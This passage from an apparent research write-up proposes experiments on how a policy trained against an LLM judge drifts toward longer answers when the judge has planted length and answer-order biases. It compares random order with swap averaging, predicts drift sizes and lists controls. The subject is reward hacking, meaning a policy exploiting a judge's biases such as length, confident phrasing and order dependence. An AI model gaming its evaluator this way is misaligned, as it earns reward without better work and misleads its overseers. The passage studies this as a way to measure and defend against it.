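When the probability is near ½, a change of 1 in log-odds changes it by about ¼, so a planted effect of 0.3 gives κ = 0.075. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 80 words, σ² is 0.64 with length measured in hundreds of words. With β = 0.05, the change in length is 0.075 × 0.64 / 0.05 = 0.96, or 96 words. This assumes that length and quality vary independently and that the policy's answers are about as good as the reference.

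The table gives the predicted change in average length, in words, after enough training for the policy to settle.

| Planted effect per 100 words, first and second slot | Policy always first | Policy always second | Random order | Both orders, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.15 and +0.15 | +48 | +48 | +48 | +48 |
| +0.3 and 0 | +96 | 0 | +48 | +48 |
| +0.3 and −0.3 | +96 | −96 | 0 | 0 |

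Averaging should produce the same drift in the second and third rows, and only the fixed orders should tell these two judges apart.

The judge will have length and order effects of its own, and longer answers may deserve some of their extra reward. The runs in the first row measure the drift from these causes. Subtracting it from the drift in the other runs with the same order rule should leave approximately the planted effect.

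Adding a first-slot bonus of 1 in log-odds would test two more predictions. The bonus should not cause drift by itself, but it should multiply the drift from the planted length effects by 1 − D², a reduction of about 21%, which lowers the predictions of 96 and 48 words to about 75 and 38. With the bonus present, random order should have the same average drift as swap averaging but vary more between runs.

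A harder test is whether averaging probabilities rewards a losing answer for making the verdict depend on order. The trainer could keep the bonus, use the effects in the last row and subtract 1 from the log-odds of every policy answer in both slots. Averaging probabilities should then make answers about 28 words longer. If the trainer adds 1 instead, so that the policy usually wins, answers should become about 28 words shorter. Averaging log-odds should produce no drift in either case. An ordinary length bias would be unlikely to explain this reversal.

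Several details could spoil the comparison:

- The trainer should not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, because under random order the division would itself weaken the updates.
- The limit on answer length should be far above the predicted lengths, so that it doesn't hide the drift as it may have done for Li and colleagues.
- Swap averaging uses two judge calls per answer, so one group of runs should use two calls with an independent random order for each. Comparing it with swap averaging would separate the benefit of balancing the orders from that of an extra call.
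- Each setting needs several runs. If average length varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 20 words, the difference between two groups of eight runs has a standard error of 10 words. That is enough to distinguish 48 from 96 and probably enough to detect a drift of 28.

The trainer should also track the number of confident phrases, the size of the order effect and an independent measure of quality. If length follows the predictions but confidence rises in only some runs, the order rule has affected something besides the planted bias.

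If the average drift differed between random order and swap averaging by more than chance would explain, the claim that they give the same expected update would be wrong in practice, perhaps because clipping treats noisy rewards differently. If swap averaging produced a clear drift in the last row with evenly matched answers, the model of separate slot effects would be incomplete.

A second stage would use the judge without any planted effects. The trainer would estimate the judge's k₁ and k₂ from edited answers, as in the earlier audit, and use them to predict the drift under averaging. Drift well beyond the prediction would suggest that the judge responds differently to the answers the policy learns to write than to the edited ones, or that length is rising along with some other feature the judge rewards.
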